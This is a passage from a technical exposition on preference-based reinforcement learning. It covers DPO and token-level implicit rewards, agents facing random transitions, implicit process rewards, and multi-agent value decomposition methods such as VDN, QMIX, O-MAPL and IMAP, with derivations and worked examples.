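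Inverse Preference Learning alternates between the two losses. It first adjusts $Q$ to fit the comparisons, with the squared penalty on the residuals to keep them from drifting upwards. It then adjusts $V$ to match $Q$, and this step can also use trajectories that nobody has compared. At the end, the policy learns to imitate the actions in the data, each weighted by $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$. Hejna and Sadigh found that other losses for $V$ also work, and their main benchmarks used one that weights positive and negative errors by fixed factors. They describe a core limitation of the method: the implicit reward keeps changing while the policy trains on it, because every update to $V$ changes the residuals.

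### From a policy to rewards

The formula for the best policy also lets us do without $Q$ and $V$. Taking logs gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})=Q-V$, so the two policies' probabilities are enough to recover the advantage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this for language models, treating a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a single action. Nothing follows the response, so its $Q$ is just its reward:

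$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

No one can compute $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for two responses to one prompt and cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts their rewards. What remains is a loss that trains the policy directly, known as DPO. Let $\hat r(x,y)$ be the log-ratio term alone, calculated with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is

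$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Hejna and Sadigh point out that their own method reduces to DPO when an episode has only one step.

This derivation gives a reward for the whole response. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, redid it with each token as an action. Appending a token to a text is deterministic, and with no discount the Bellman equation gives

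$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

The middle expression is the token's advantage, measured relative to the soft value. The right-hand expression is the original reward plus the change in the potential $V$. A log-ratio reward is therefore a shaped version of the original reward and has the same best policy. Over a whole response, the values telescope, so the log-ratio rewards sum to the return minus $V(s_0)$. Two responses to the same prompt share $V(s_0)$, so it cancels in the DPO loss, and training on whole responses also produces a reward for every token. This cancellation requires finished responses to the same prompt, so it does not generally hold for clips that begin in different states, like those Christiano and colleagues showed to people.

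Here are three tokens of a response, with $\beta=0.1$.

| Token | Reference probability | Trained probability | Log-ratio reward | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.069 | 0.069 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.069 | 0.000 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.110 | 0.110 |

Doubling a probability gives a reward of $0.1\times\log 2$, halving it gives $-0.1\times\log 2$, and tripling it gives $0.1\times\log 3$, so the three rewards sum to about 0.110. The probability of the whole response rises from 0.01 to 0.03, and 0.1 times the log of that ratio is also about 0.110.

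The reward depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so going from 0.001 to 0.002 gives the same reward as going from 0.4 to 0.8. If the reference model already gives a token a probability of 0.9, the token's reward can be at most 0.011, however important the token is. This limit makes sense for an advantage, since an action that the reference policy nearly always takes can't be much better than that policy's usual behaviour, but it makes the reward less suitable for grading the step. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) objects that generation probabilities heavily influence these rewards and that the reference model can add outliers.

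The log-ratio also gives a single set of step rewards for the key-and-door game, where three different rewards fit the comparison of A and B equally well. Suppose that $\beta=1$ and that the reference policy chooses evenly between opening and wandering, and then between exiting and waiting at the door. The end-loaded reward yields log-ratios of +0.48 for opening, +0.57 for exiting, −0.95 for wandering and −1.43 for waiting at the open door. The progress and erratic rewards yield the same numbers if they are proper shaping in every state, because the change in $V$ cancels any potential. Trajectory A scores 1.05 and trajectory B −0.95, so the gap is still 2. The log-ratio rewards opening the door, which the erratic reward penalized, and it penalizes both ways of losing at the step where the agent went wrong.

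However, these numbers assume the optimal policy for a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that any language model is optimal for some reward over tokens, so we can call the log-ratios between any two models advantages, but we can't tell from them whether that reward is the intended one. Their evidence for credit assignment was a few colour-coded examples in which a model trained with DPO singled out the false details inserted into a summary.

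### Random transitions and agents that use tools

An agent that searches the web or talks to a user does not control what comes back. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, rework the derivation for random transitions. The advantage of a step is now $r+\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s)$, and the values no longer telescope. Regrouping the terms gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)-V(s_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]-V(s_{t+1})\Big).$$

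The last sum measures luck, and is negative when events turned out better than expected and positive when they turned out worse. It averages zero over many episodes, but it is zero in every episode only if transitions are deterministic or chance never affects the value of the next state.

Suppose an agent queries a server that answers half the time. The return is 1 if the server answers and 0 if it gives an error, whatever the agent does afterwards. No action is better than any other, so the trained policy matches the reference and every log-ratio is 0. The formula also gives 0, since the lucky run yields $1-0.5+(0.5-1)=0$ and the unlucky run yields $0-0.5+(0.5-0)=0$. Zero is the right score for the agent's choices. Oh and colleagues prove that the log-ratio of the optimal policy remains an exact advantage when transitions are random, and they therefore recommend it for scoring agents.

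But the labels still rank the lucky run above the unlucky one. A Bradley–Terry model of the returns gives this preference a probability of 73 per cent, while the optimal log-ratios give it 50 per cent. With few samples, DPO can reduce its loss by raising the probability of the actions the agent took after the server answered and lowering the probability of those it took after the error. With many samples, these updates cancel because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1.

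More data does not remove every error. In the earlier choice between a certain return of 5 and an even gamble on 0 or 20, the gamble wins only half the comparisons, so the log-ratios that best fit the labels are almost equal. DPO would leave the agent nearly indifferent, although the gamble has the higher average return. The Q/V residual has a similar weakness if the program uses the value of the observed next state instead of the average over all possible next states. In the server example, correct values would then give both runs a score of 0.5.

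How much the leftover terms matter depends on the tool. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) classifies mathematical problems with symbolic checkers and code run on deterministic tests as deterministic environments, and says these cover most practical uses of verifiable rewards. The leftover terms are therefore zero for a coding agent with fixed tests. They would be nonzero if the agent had to deal with an unreliable server, changing search results or a live customer.

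Tool use also makes it harder to train an accurate value function. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes how a tool's output enters the context as a whole block of tokens between two of the agent's responses. Programs usually mask those tokens because the agent did not choose them, but the state still changes suddenly.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that DPO doesn't extend to several turns, because the normalising constant depends on the state and no longer cancels. In a deterministic environment the values telescope and remove this obstacle, so the objection applies mainly to environments with random transitions. Their alternative penalises differences in how often the trained and reference policies visit each state–action pair. The transition probabilities then cancel because they are the same under both policies. After a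 correction for length, the loss looks like DPO with weights that decline along the trajectory. With a discount of 0.9 and three turns, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.30. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the environment may not permit the ideal pattern of visits, and that in general no loss can optimise the objective exactly over several turns in a changing environment.

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate one log-ratio for each complete agent action, including the reasoning before it. This avoids token-level rewards, whose noise they consider harmful in long episodes. Their proof that the loss corresponds to a step-by-step reward extends the token-level argument and does not address random transitions.

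### What the running sum means

The running sum in the table has a meaning of its own. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, define the learned total reward of a response as $r(y)=\beta\log[\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$ and prove that, after any number of tokens $t$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})}=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\Big].$$

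The right-hand side is the soft value of the learned total reward when the reference model completes the response. The equation holds because $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the trained model's probability of the whole response divided by the reference model's. This ratio is the product of a ratio for the prefix and a ratio for the rest, and the ratio for the rest averages 1 over the reference model's completions because the trained model's probabilities sum to 1.

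We can check this in the table, where the running sum is 0 after two tokens. Suppose the third token ends the response. The reference model has probability 0.1 of choosing the token shown, which makes the ratio for the whole response 3. It has probability 0.9 of choosing some other token, and the ratio then averages 7/9, since the trained model gives those tokens a total probability of 0.7. The average over all completions is $0.3+0.7=1$, and its log is 0, which matches the running sum.

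The identity holds for any two language models, regardless of the loss used to train them. A model trained only on final results can therefore score a partial solution, which makes it an implicit process reward model. The score depends strongly on $\beta$. Suppose one completion in ten has a learned total of 1 and the rest have 0. The average is 0.1, and the soft value is 0.16 when $\beta=1$ but 0.88 when $\beta=0.05$, the setting Yuan and colleagues used. When $\beta$ is small, the score mostly reflects whether success is possible from the partial solution, and much less how likely it is.

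Yuan and colleagues suggest that a soft value, which lies between the average and the maximum, might avoid the errors of two other ways to label a step. Both sample completions from the step. One records the share that succeed, which can be too low for a weak model on a hard problem. The other records whether any succeeds, which is too generous. But the soft value lies between the average and maximum of the learned total, so these bounds don't help if that total is wrong.

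### Why the split can still be poorly determined

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training constrains only the sum of the log-ratios, while users of the model read them token by token. They call the local credits "weakly identified" because many ways of dividing the sum fit the final outcome equally well. This seems to contradict the identity, which fixes every running sum.

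The two claims assume different information. If we know the learned total for every possible completion, the identity fixes the value of each prefix, and the difference between the values of consecutive prefixes gives each token's reward. But training constrains the total only on the responses it samples. For the response in the table, another model could leave the first two tokens' probabilities unchanged and triple only the third. Its rewards would be 0, 0 and 0.110, with the same total. The models differ on responses that share the first token and then diverge. The model in the table raises the combined probability of those responses from 0.1 to 0.3, while the other leaves it at 0.1. If the data contain no such response, the loss does not distinguish the two models.

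Yuan and colleagues trained on eight solutions per problem, a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The network has to generalise from similar text to cover the rest, so it can give credit to a feature that merely accompanies success, such as the format of the answer. The loss does little to prevent this early in training, because it pushes up the log-probability of every token in a preferred response with equal weight. That push is weaker for tokens the model already assigns a probability near one, because of how the network turns its outputs into probabilities. The first tokens to gain credit may therefore be the least predictable ones, whether or not they mattered.

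### Pairs or single outcomes

The identity does not require comparisons. Yuan and colleagues also train on single responses with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. With $z=1$ for a correct response and $z=0$ for a wrong one,

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}=-z\log\sigma\big(r(y)\big)-(1-z)\log\big[1-\sigma\big(r(y)\big)\big].$$

Pairing requires a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, so it can't use questions that the model always solves or always fails. If each attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time, two attempts form a usable pair in only 18 per cent of cases. Cross-entropy uses every response, even when there is only one per question. Yuan and colleagues found that it worked better when data was scarce, but that with eight responses per question, using the models' scores to select among candidate answers gave an average accuracy of 50.4 per cent for DPO and 48.4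 per cent for cross-entropy.

The losses also treat the level of the reward differently. A pairwise loss uses only the difference between the two responses' total rewards, so anything that depends only on the question, such as its difficulty, cancels, and both totals can be negative. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average implicit reward over the reference model's own responses is minus $\beta$ times a KL divergence, so it falls as the trained model moves away from the reference model. If the reference model was first trained to imitate the preferred responses, as is common, the implicit rewards of those responses fall too, even while their gap over the rejected responses widens.

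Cross-entropy, on the other hand, compares the total with a fixed threshold of zero, and the log-ratio can't move freely relative to that threshold. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. Training can raise the combined probability of all correct responses to at most 1, a factor of $1/p$. The total, averaged over correct responses sampled from the reference model, is therefore at most $\beta\log(1/p)$. With $\beta=0.05$ and $p=0.01$ this is 0.23, which the logistic function turns into a 56 per cent chance of being correct, although all of those responses are correct. Individual responses in the training set can score higher, but only if other correct responses score lower. The totals can still rank answers to the same question, but they are not reliable as probabilities of success or for comparing answers to different questions.

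Gao and colleagues keep the single outcomes but apply a cross-entropy loss after every token. They divide the running sum by the number of tokens so far and train this average to predict whether the response eventually succeeds. A correct step in a failed solution rightly gets a negative label, because the label records only how one continuation from that prefix turned out. Over many samples, a prefix that usually leads to success will have mostly positive labels. The target is now the chance that the policy generating the data succeeds from that prefix. This chance changes as the policy improves, so Gao and colleagues keep retraining the model on recent responses. The identity still holds for the running sums, so they can't match an arbitrary set of success rates exactly. Gao and colleagues treat the result mainly as a score for telling good prefixes from bad ones, not as a calibrated probability.

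## Splitting a team's value among its agents

A Q/V residual for a whole team divides the result of a battle among time steps, but it gives every unit the same reward at each step. To reward the units separately, we have to split the team's value into one part per unit. The units train with shared information but later act alone, an arrangement called centralised training with decentralised execution.

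A single value function for the whole team fits this arrangement badly. Five units with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions in every state, and a unit that observes only its surroundings can't work out which of them is best. Value decomposition replaces the single function with a combination of one function per agent. The parts can agree with the whole in three respects:

- The action that each agent's own function ranks highest belongs to the best joint action for the team.
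- The agents' advantages, suitably weighted, add up to the team's advantage.
- The agents' policy gradients add up to the gradient of the team's objective.

"Consistency" can refer to any of these, but only agreement between the gradients ensures that training moves the policies in the direction that most improves the team's score.

### Agreeing on the best action

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, call agreement on the best action the individual-global-max condition, or IGM. Write $q_i$ for the function of agent $i$ and $o_i$ for what that agent has observed so far. The condition is

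$$\arg\max_{\mathbf a} Q_{\text{tot}}(s,\mathbf a)=\Big(\arg\max_{a_1} q_1(o_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} q_n(o_n,a_n)\Big).$$

If it holds, each unit can choose for itself and the team still plays its best joint action. Training also needs less computation, because finding that joint action for five units takes 50 evaluations instead of 100,000.

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to add the functions. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) do this in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, whose method, VDN, sets $Q_{\text{tot}}=\sum_i q_i$. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026), which extends the condition to uncertain environments, includes the short proof that a sum satisfies it. No joint action can score more than the sum of the individual maxima, and the team reaches that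 sum when each agent picks the action that maximizes its own function.

VDN trains the sum on the team's reward, so the separate functions need not match any individual agent's reward. We could add 5 to one agent's function and subtract 5 from another's without changing the sum or anyone's choice. Sunehag and colleagues wanted to solve two problems. The first is that agents that learn independently from the team's reward receive spurious signals, because a teammate may have earned the reward out of their sight. They call the second the lazy agent problem. When one central learner controlled two agents, it often settled on a policy in which only one of them did anything. They give the example of a football team that learns from goals scored. The weaker striker's shots usually turn out worse than the better striker's, so the weaker striker learns to stop shooting and never improves.

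A sum of the agents' individual values can represent only some team values. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) includes a game in which two agents each choose A or B and share the payoff.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 1 | 8 |

Switching from A to B gains agent 1 one point if its partner plays A and seven if its partner plays B. A sum of per-agent values has to give the switch the same value in both cases. If the agents try all four combinations equally often, the best additive fit is −1.5 when both play A, 2.5 when they differ and 6.5 when both play B. Both agents still correctly choose B, but the fit values the game at 6.5 instead of 8. Rashid and colleagues added an earlier decision, in which agent 1 chose between this game and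 one that always paid 7. VDN learned a value of about 6.5 for the first game, so agent 1 chose the second and the team got 7 instead of 8. The agents can therefore agree on the best action in every state and still choose badly, because earlier decisions depend on the values learned for later states.

QMIX, the method that Rashid and colleagues propose, allows any combination in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team's:

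$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial q_i}\ \ge\ 0 \quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

This is enough to satisfy the individual-global-max condition. A mixing network with non-negative weights combines the agents' values, and a second network sets those weights from the full state of the simulation. The team needs neither network after training. QMIX can represent the game above exactly, for instance by giving each agent a value of 0 for A and 1 for B, then mapping totals of 0, 1 and 2 to payoffs of 0, 1 and 8. In the two-step version, QMIX learned the payoff of 8 and chose that game.

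But QMIX cannot represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what its partner does at the same moment. If the payoff for both playing A rises from 0 to 2, A becomes the best reply to A while B remains the best reply to B, so no fixed ranking of one agent's actions fits both cases. The closest monotone fit still gives 8 to both playing B and gives 1.33 to every other combination, so the best joint action still has the highest value.

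An additive or monotone fit may miss the best joint action when failed coordination scores badly. Suppose two units each choose between attacking, guarding and waiting, and the team scores 8 if both attack, −20 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If training tries all nine combinations equally often, attacking averages −10.7 for each unit and the other two actions average −6.7, so an additive fit ranks attacking last. The best monotone fit also ranks it last, with a squared error of 627, while the best monotone fit that ranks attacking first for both units has an error of 800. The game still satisfies the individual-global-max condition, because two individual functions that rank attacking first would produce the best joint action. Son and colleagues report a simple game in which both VDN and QMIX missed the best joint action.

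Their own method, QTRAN, trains an unrestricted team value alongside an additive one. At the joint action with the highest additive value, the two must be equal, apart from a correction that depends only on what the agents have observed. At every other joint action, the corrected additive value must be at least as high as the team value. This ensures that no joint action has a higher team value than the one the agents choose. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) points out that the proofs show that QTRAN satisfies the condition, but not that it can represent every function that does, as some readers have thought. In practice QTRAN only penalises violations of these constraints, and Rashid and colleagues found that this worked poorly in StarCraft battles.

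Theory also gives a reason to use richer combinations than a sum. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) shows that repeated fitting with an additive function can diverge without limit. In the problems it studies, fitting with the full set of functions that satisfy the individual-global-max condition converges to the best policy.

### Fitting a linear mixture to comparisons

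VDN, QMIX and QTRAN learn from numerical rewards. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) fits a team's values to trajectory comparisons, which contain less information, and returns to a linear combination of the agents' values. It extends Inverse Preference Learning to teams and works from a fixed data set. Each agent has an action value $q_i$ and a state value $v_i$. One mixing network with non-negative weights combines the action values into $Q_{\text{tot}}$ and the state values into $V_{\text{tot}}$. The Bradley–Terry loss uses the team's residual, $Q_{\text{tot}}-\gamma V_{\text{tot}}$, to train the action values and the mixing weights. The Extreme-V loss then moves $V_{\text{tot}}$ towards the soft value of $Q_{\text{tot}}$.

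Bui, Mai and Nguyen give two reasons for keeping the mixture linear. In earlier work with fixed data sets, two-layer mixing networks overfitted and performed worse than single-layer ones. A linear mixture also makes the likelihood of the comparisons concave in the agents' action values and the V loss convex in their state values, so neither has a false optimum where training could get stuck. They show that a second layer removes this property, and they construct a counterexample for the V loss with a single agent.

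The second reason is weaker than it sounds. The likelihood is concave in the action values when the weights are fixed, and in the weights when the action values are fixed, but not in both together, because the two are multiplied. The result also doesn't extend to the parameters of the neural networks that compute the values. The best split is not unique either, since we can still add a constant to one agent's function and subtract it from another's without changing the total, so the comparisons can determine at most $Q_{\text{tot}}$.

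O-MAPL then trains each agent to imitate the actions in the data, weighted by $e^{(Q_{\text{tot}}-V_{\text{tot}})/\beta}$. The weight at a given step is the same for every agent, so an idle unit's action counts as much as that of the unit that won the fight, and only averaging over many examples separates them. Bui, Mai and Nguyen prove that the separately trained policies, multiplied together, also solve the imitation problem for the whole team, a result they call global–local consistency. It holds because the log of a product is a sum of logs, which splits the team's problem into one problem per agent. The result applies to imitating a fixed data set, and an agent that keeps acting and learning needs a different guarantee.

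One option is to compute each policy directly from its agent's own $q_i$ and $v_i$, but the resulting probabilities need not sum to 1. The V loss constrains only the mixture, so an individual $v_i$ may not be the soft value of its own $q_i$. This mismatch also causes problems when the agents train on local rewards.

### The IMAP algorithm

IMAP, from the working paper on sparse rewards by Bui and colleagues, keeps the linear mixture but trains on new episodes as the team plays. It also gives each agent its own advantage. Each agent has two local functions, or heads, $q_i(o_i,a_i)$ and $v_i(o_i)$. The mixture is

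$$Q_{\text{tot}}=\sum_i \alpha_i q_i, \qquad V_{\text{tot}}=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\text{softplus}(\omega_i)}{\sum_j \text{softplus}(\omega_j)},$$

where softplus$(x)=\log(1+e^x)$ turns any trainable number $\omega_i$ into a positive one. The weights $\alpha_i$ therefore sum to 1. They are the same for $Q$ and $V$ and in every state, whereas the weights in O-MAPL vary with the observations. If a unit matters more late in a battle than early on, its heads have to reflect this, because its weight cannot.

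Each agent then has its own Q/V residual, and the weighted sum of these residuals is the team's reward:

$$\hat R=\sum_i\alpha_i r_i, \qquad r_i=q_i(o_i,a_i)-\gamma\,v_i(o_i').$$

Here $o_i'$ is what the agent has observed by the next step, and a subscript $t$ will mark the rewards at step $t$.

The program forms each comparison by pairing a win with a loss or, when outcomes are numbers, an episode above the running median with one below it. The Bradley–Terry loss on the trajectory scores, with its squared penalty on the rewards, trains the $q_i$ and the weights while the $v_i$ stay fixed. The Extreme-V loss then trains the $v_i$ so that $V_{\text{tot}}$ follows the soft value of $Q_{\text{tot}}$ on stored actions. If all stored episodes have the same outcome, the program skips both updates.

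A further value function, the central critic $V_\phi(s)$, estimates the team's future learned reward from the full state. It is separate from $V_{\text{tot}}$, and its purpose is to reduce noise in the advantages. Let $B_t=\gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1})-V_\phi(s_t)$. The team's advantage and each agent's local advantage are both generalised advantage estimates:

$$\hat A^{\text{team}}_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\big(\hat R_{t+l}+B_{t+l}\big), \qquad \hat A_{i,t}=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\big(r_{i,t+l}+B_{t+l}\big).$$

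Finally, each agent makes a PPO update using its own advantage, with the PPO term multiplied by the agent's weight $\alpha_i$. The team's advantages train the critic. In the experiments, each round consisted of new battles, five updates of the action values and weights, five updates of the state values, and ten passes of PPO with the reward model frozen.

The local advantages add up to the team's advantage because the weights sum to 1:

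$$\sum_i\alpha_i\,(r_{i,t}+B_t)=\hat R_t+B_t\sum_i\alpha_i=\hat R_t+B_t,$$

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\hat A_{i,t}=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\sum_i\alpha_i\,(r_{i,t+l}+B_{t+l})=\hat A^{\text{team}}_t.$$

If the weights summed to 2, the sum would count the critic's term twice. The identity holds exactly for every sampled episode, however badly the heads fit, so it can help check the code but is no evidence that the credit is right.

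### Advantages that add up to a wrong gradient

Suppose a scout opens a gate with probability one half, and a runner then goes through if the gate is open. Neither agent has any other choice. The two agents have equal weights, there is no discounting, the critic always outputs zero, and the advantages use whole returns.

In one reward model, the scout's action value is +1 for opening the gate and −1 for leaving it shut, and every other value is zero. A second model has errors in the state values after the scout has acted. If the gate is open, the scout's state value is 1 too high and the runner's is 1 too low. If the gate is shut, the signs of these errors are reversed. The errors cancel in the mixture, so $Q_{\text{tot}}$ and $V_{\text{tot}}$ are the same in both models. They therefore give every trajectory the same score and have the same comparison loss and V loss.

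| Model | Scout's action | Scout's advantage | Runner's advantage | Team's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without errors | Opens the gate | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Without errors | Leaves it shut | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| With errors | Opens the gate | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| With errors | Leaves it shut | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The weighted advantages add up in every row, but a policy gradient multiplies each agent's advantage by the gradient of the log-probability of that agent's own action. The runner has no choice, so its advantage of +1 or −1 contributes nothing to the gradient. If the scout opens the gate with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, the gradient of the team's score with respect to $\theta$ is 0.25 under both models. The scout's weighted local gradient is also 0.25 without the errors, but it is 0 with them, so the scout would never learn to open the gate.

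The errors move the credit for the scout's decision into the runner's later rewards. Something similar can happen whenever one agent's action changes another's situation. For example, a unit that draws enemy fire changes the states in which its teammates act, which may change their rewards. That effect is included in the team's return but not in the unit's own advantage.

In a task with only one step there are no later rewards to change, and the two gradients agree. Write $z_i=\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)$ for the factor that multiplies the advantage of agent $i$. Teammates choose independently given the state, and $z_i$ averages zero, so their terms drop out:

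$$\mathbb E\Big[z_i\Big(\sum_j\alpha_j q_j-V_\phi\Big)\Big]=\alpha_i\,\mathbb E[z_i q_i].$$

This also explains why IMAP multiplies each local PPO term by $\alpha_i$. An agent that trains on the team's advantage needs no such factor, because the team's reward already includes the weight.

### Compatibility error and the full-return bound

The remedy for longer tasks is to make each agent's state value match its own action values. Regroup the residuals of agent $i$ over a finished episode of $H$ steps, as with a single agent's score, and its return becomes

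$$G_i=v_i(o_{i,0})+\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[q_i(o_{i,t},a_{i,t})-v_i(o_{i,t})\big].$$

Once the state at step $t$ is known, the average of the bracket is the compatibility error:

$$e_{i,t}(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_i}\big[q_i(o_i,a)\big]-v_i(o_i).$$

A teammate's earlier action can change the expected value of $G_i$ only by leading to states where this error is larger or smaller, so it has no effect if the error at each step is the same in every state. Any credit the scout gets from the comparisons for opening the gate must then appear in the scout's own action value, where its training can use it.

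Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest range of the compatibility error across states, over all agents and steps. It is 2 in the second model of the gate example, where the scout's error is −1 with the gate open and +1 with it shut. For full returns ($\lambda=1$), Bui and colleagues prove that

$$\big\|g_{\text{local}}-\nabla J_{\hat R}\big\|\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\gamma^t.$$

Here $g_{\text{local}}$ is the sum of the weighted local gradients, and $J_{\hat R}$ is the learned objective, the expected trajectory score. The norm measures the largest error in the predicted gain per unit of policy change, for small changes. The Fisher information matrix measures the size of a change by how much it alters the probabilities of whole trajectories. The factor of one half appears because a quantity confined to an interval has a standard deviation of at most half the interval's length.

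With $\varepsilon=0.2$, $H=10$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is about 0.86. In the same norm, the team gradient is never larger than the standard deviation of the trajectory score. If wins score 2, losses score 0 and the team wins half its battles, that standard deviation is 1, so the bound allows an error almost as large as the largest possible gradient. For a battle of 200 steps, the bound rises to 8.6, which is too large to be informative. These are worst cases, and the errors in tests on a small relay task stayed well below the bound. The bound doesn't grow with the number of agents. Its constant can't be improved, because Bui and colleagues construct a two-agent case that reaches the bound.

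At $\lambda=1$ the gradient error is zero if, at each step after the first, every agent's compatibility error is the same in all states. For example, a state value that is too high by 3 everywhere adds no gradient error. Only steps where the error varies between states add to the bound, so a long idle stretch at the end of an episode may add nothing. The gradients also agree exactly if the task has one step, later rewards have zero weight, or no action affects the next state. With a single agent, full returns give the right gradient whatever the compatibility error, because there are no teammates' rewards to leave out.

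IMAP's losses do not force the error to be constant. The V loss constrains only the mixture, which allows opposite errors like those of the scout and the runner. It also fits V to a soft value over stored actions, while the compatibility error uses the plain average over the current policy's actions. In the key-and-door game, the choice between actions worth 2 and 0 has an average of 1 but a soft value of 1.43 at $\beta=1$, the setting in the experiments, so the error is −0.43 even with a perfect fit. The error is 0 in a state where the agent has only one action, so it varies between states.

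The experiments trained with $\lambda=0.95$, where the bound does not apply. Bui and colleagues derive an exact identity for any $\lambda$, in which the error depends on how much each agent's action changes the expected value of the following quantity at the next step:

$$F_{i,t}=\alpha_i\,\mathbb E\sum_{k\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^k\big[(1-\lambda)D_i+\lambda e_i\big]_{t+k}-\mathbb E\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\Big[\sum_j\alpha_j e_j\Big]_{t+k}, \qquad D_i=V_\phi-v_i.$$

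The new term $D_i$ is the gap between the central critic's estimate of the whole team's value and the state value of one agent. With $\lambda=0.95$ the bracket is $0.05D_i+0.95e_i$. The $D_i$ term accumulates over many steps, so with $\gamma=0.99$, a gap that persists through a long episode contributes up to about 0.84 times its size, before weighting by $\alpha_i$. Constant compatibility errors are therefore no longer enough for exact agreement.

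Both results apply to the expected gradient at the policy that collected the data, so they don't cover ten passes of clipped PPO on a finite batch. Cutting an episode short adds further terms, and in the robot-control tasks IMAP updated the policy from 200-step stretches of episodes that could last 1,000 steps.

The bound and the identity compare the local gradients with the gradient of the learned objective. If the fitted reward scores retreating higher than winning, an exact local gradient trains the units to retreat. To guarantee more wins, the trajectory score must also be calibrated to the terminal outcome.

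### A minimum signal in AND/OR tasks

Even ideal local values may contain too little information to train on, because noise can hide an agent's effect if its action barely changes the team's average chance of success. The second theorem from Bui and colleagues sets a lower limit on this effect for a restricted class of tasks. In these tasks, each agent independently makes one yes-or-no decision, and the outcome is an AND/OR expression in which every agent appears once. An AND means that several agents must all act, and an OR means that any one of several routes is enough.

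The ideal local value of an action is the team's chance of success given that action, averaged over what the other agents might do. The signal is the variance of this value, summed over the agents. The theorem gives a lower limit on the signal when the team succeeds at most half the time. This limit depends on the team's success rate, the smallest probability with which any agent acts, and the size of the largest group that must act together. Adding agents does not lower the limit if these three quantities stay the same.

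A team of four units, for example, is split into two pairs and wins if both members of either pair attack. If each unit attacks half the time, the team wins 44 per cent of its battles. It wins 62.5 per cent of those in which a given unit attacks and 25 per cent of those in which the unit holds back. The signal is 0.141, or 57 per cent of the variance of the outcome, so each unit could learn a good deal from its own record alone. This signal equals the theorem's lower limit, which is reached when separate groups of equal size can each win alone and every agent acts with the same minimum probability. If all four units must attack together to win, the signal falls to 0.016.

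Many forms of cooperation lie outside this class, such as opening the door that requires two levers to match. If each agent sets one lever at random, the door opens half the time for either position of a given lever, so the signal is zero. The proof also requires each agent to appear only once in the expression. Bui and colleagues extend it to tasks with one extra group that overlaps the others, but not to arbitrary overlaps. Unlike the gradient bound, this theorem concerns the true outcome, and it describes ideal local values rather than the heads that IMAP fits.

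## How many comparisons are enough: results from statistical theory

Theorists ask how many labelled trajectories a learner needs to find a policy whose expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Most of their results concern a fixed data set of $n$ trajectories, each $H$ steps long, collected with a single data policy $\mu$. The number needed grows with $H$ and with the precision required, but whether it is manageable usually depends on coverage, which is how well the data include the states and actions that the new policy will visit.

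### Coverage by step and by trajectory

Let $P_\pi(h,s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $P_\pi(\tau)$ be its probability of producing the whole trajectory $\tau$. Theorists measure coverage with one of two coefficients:

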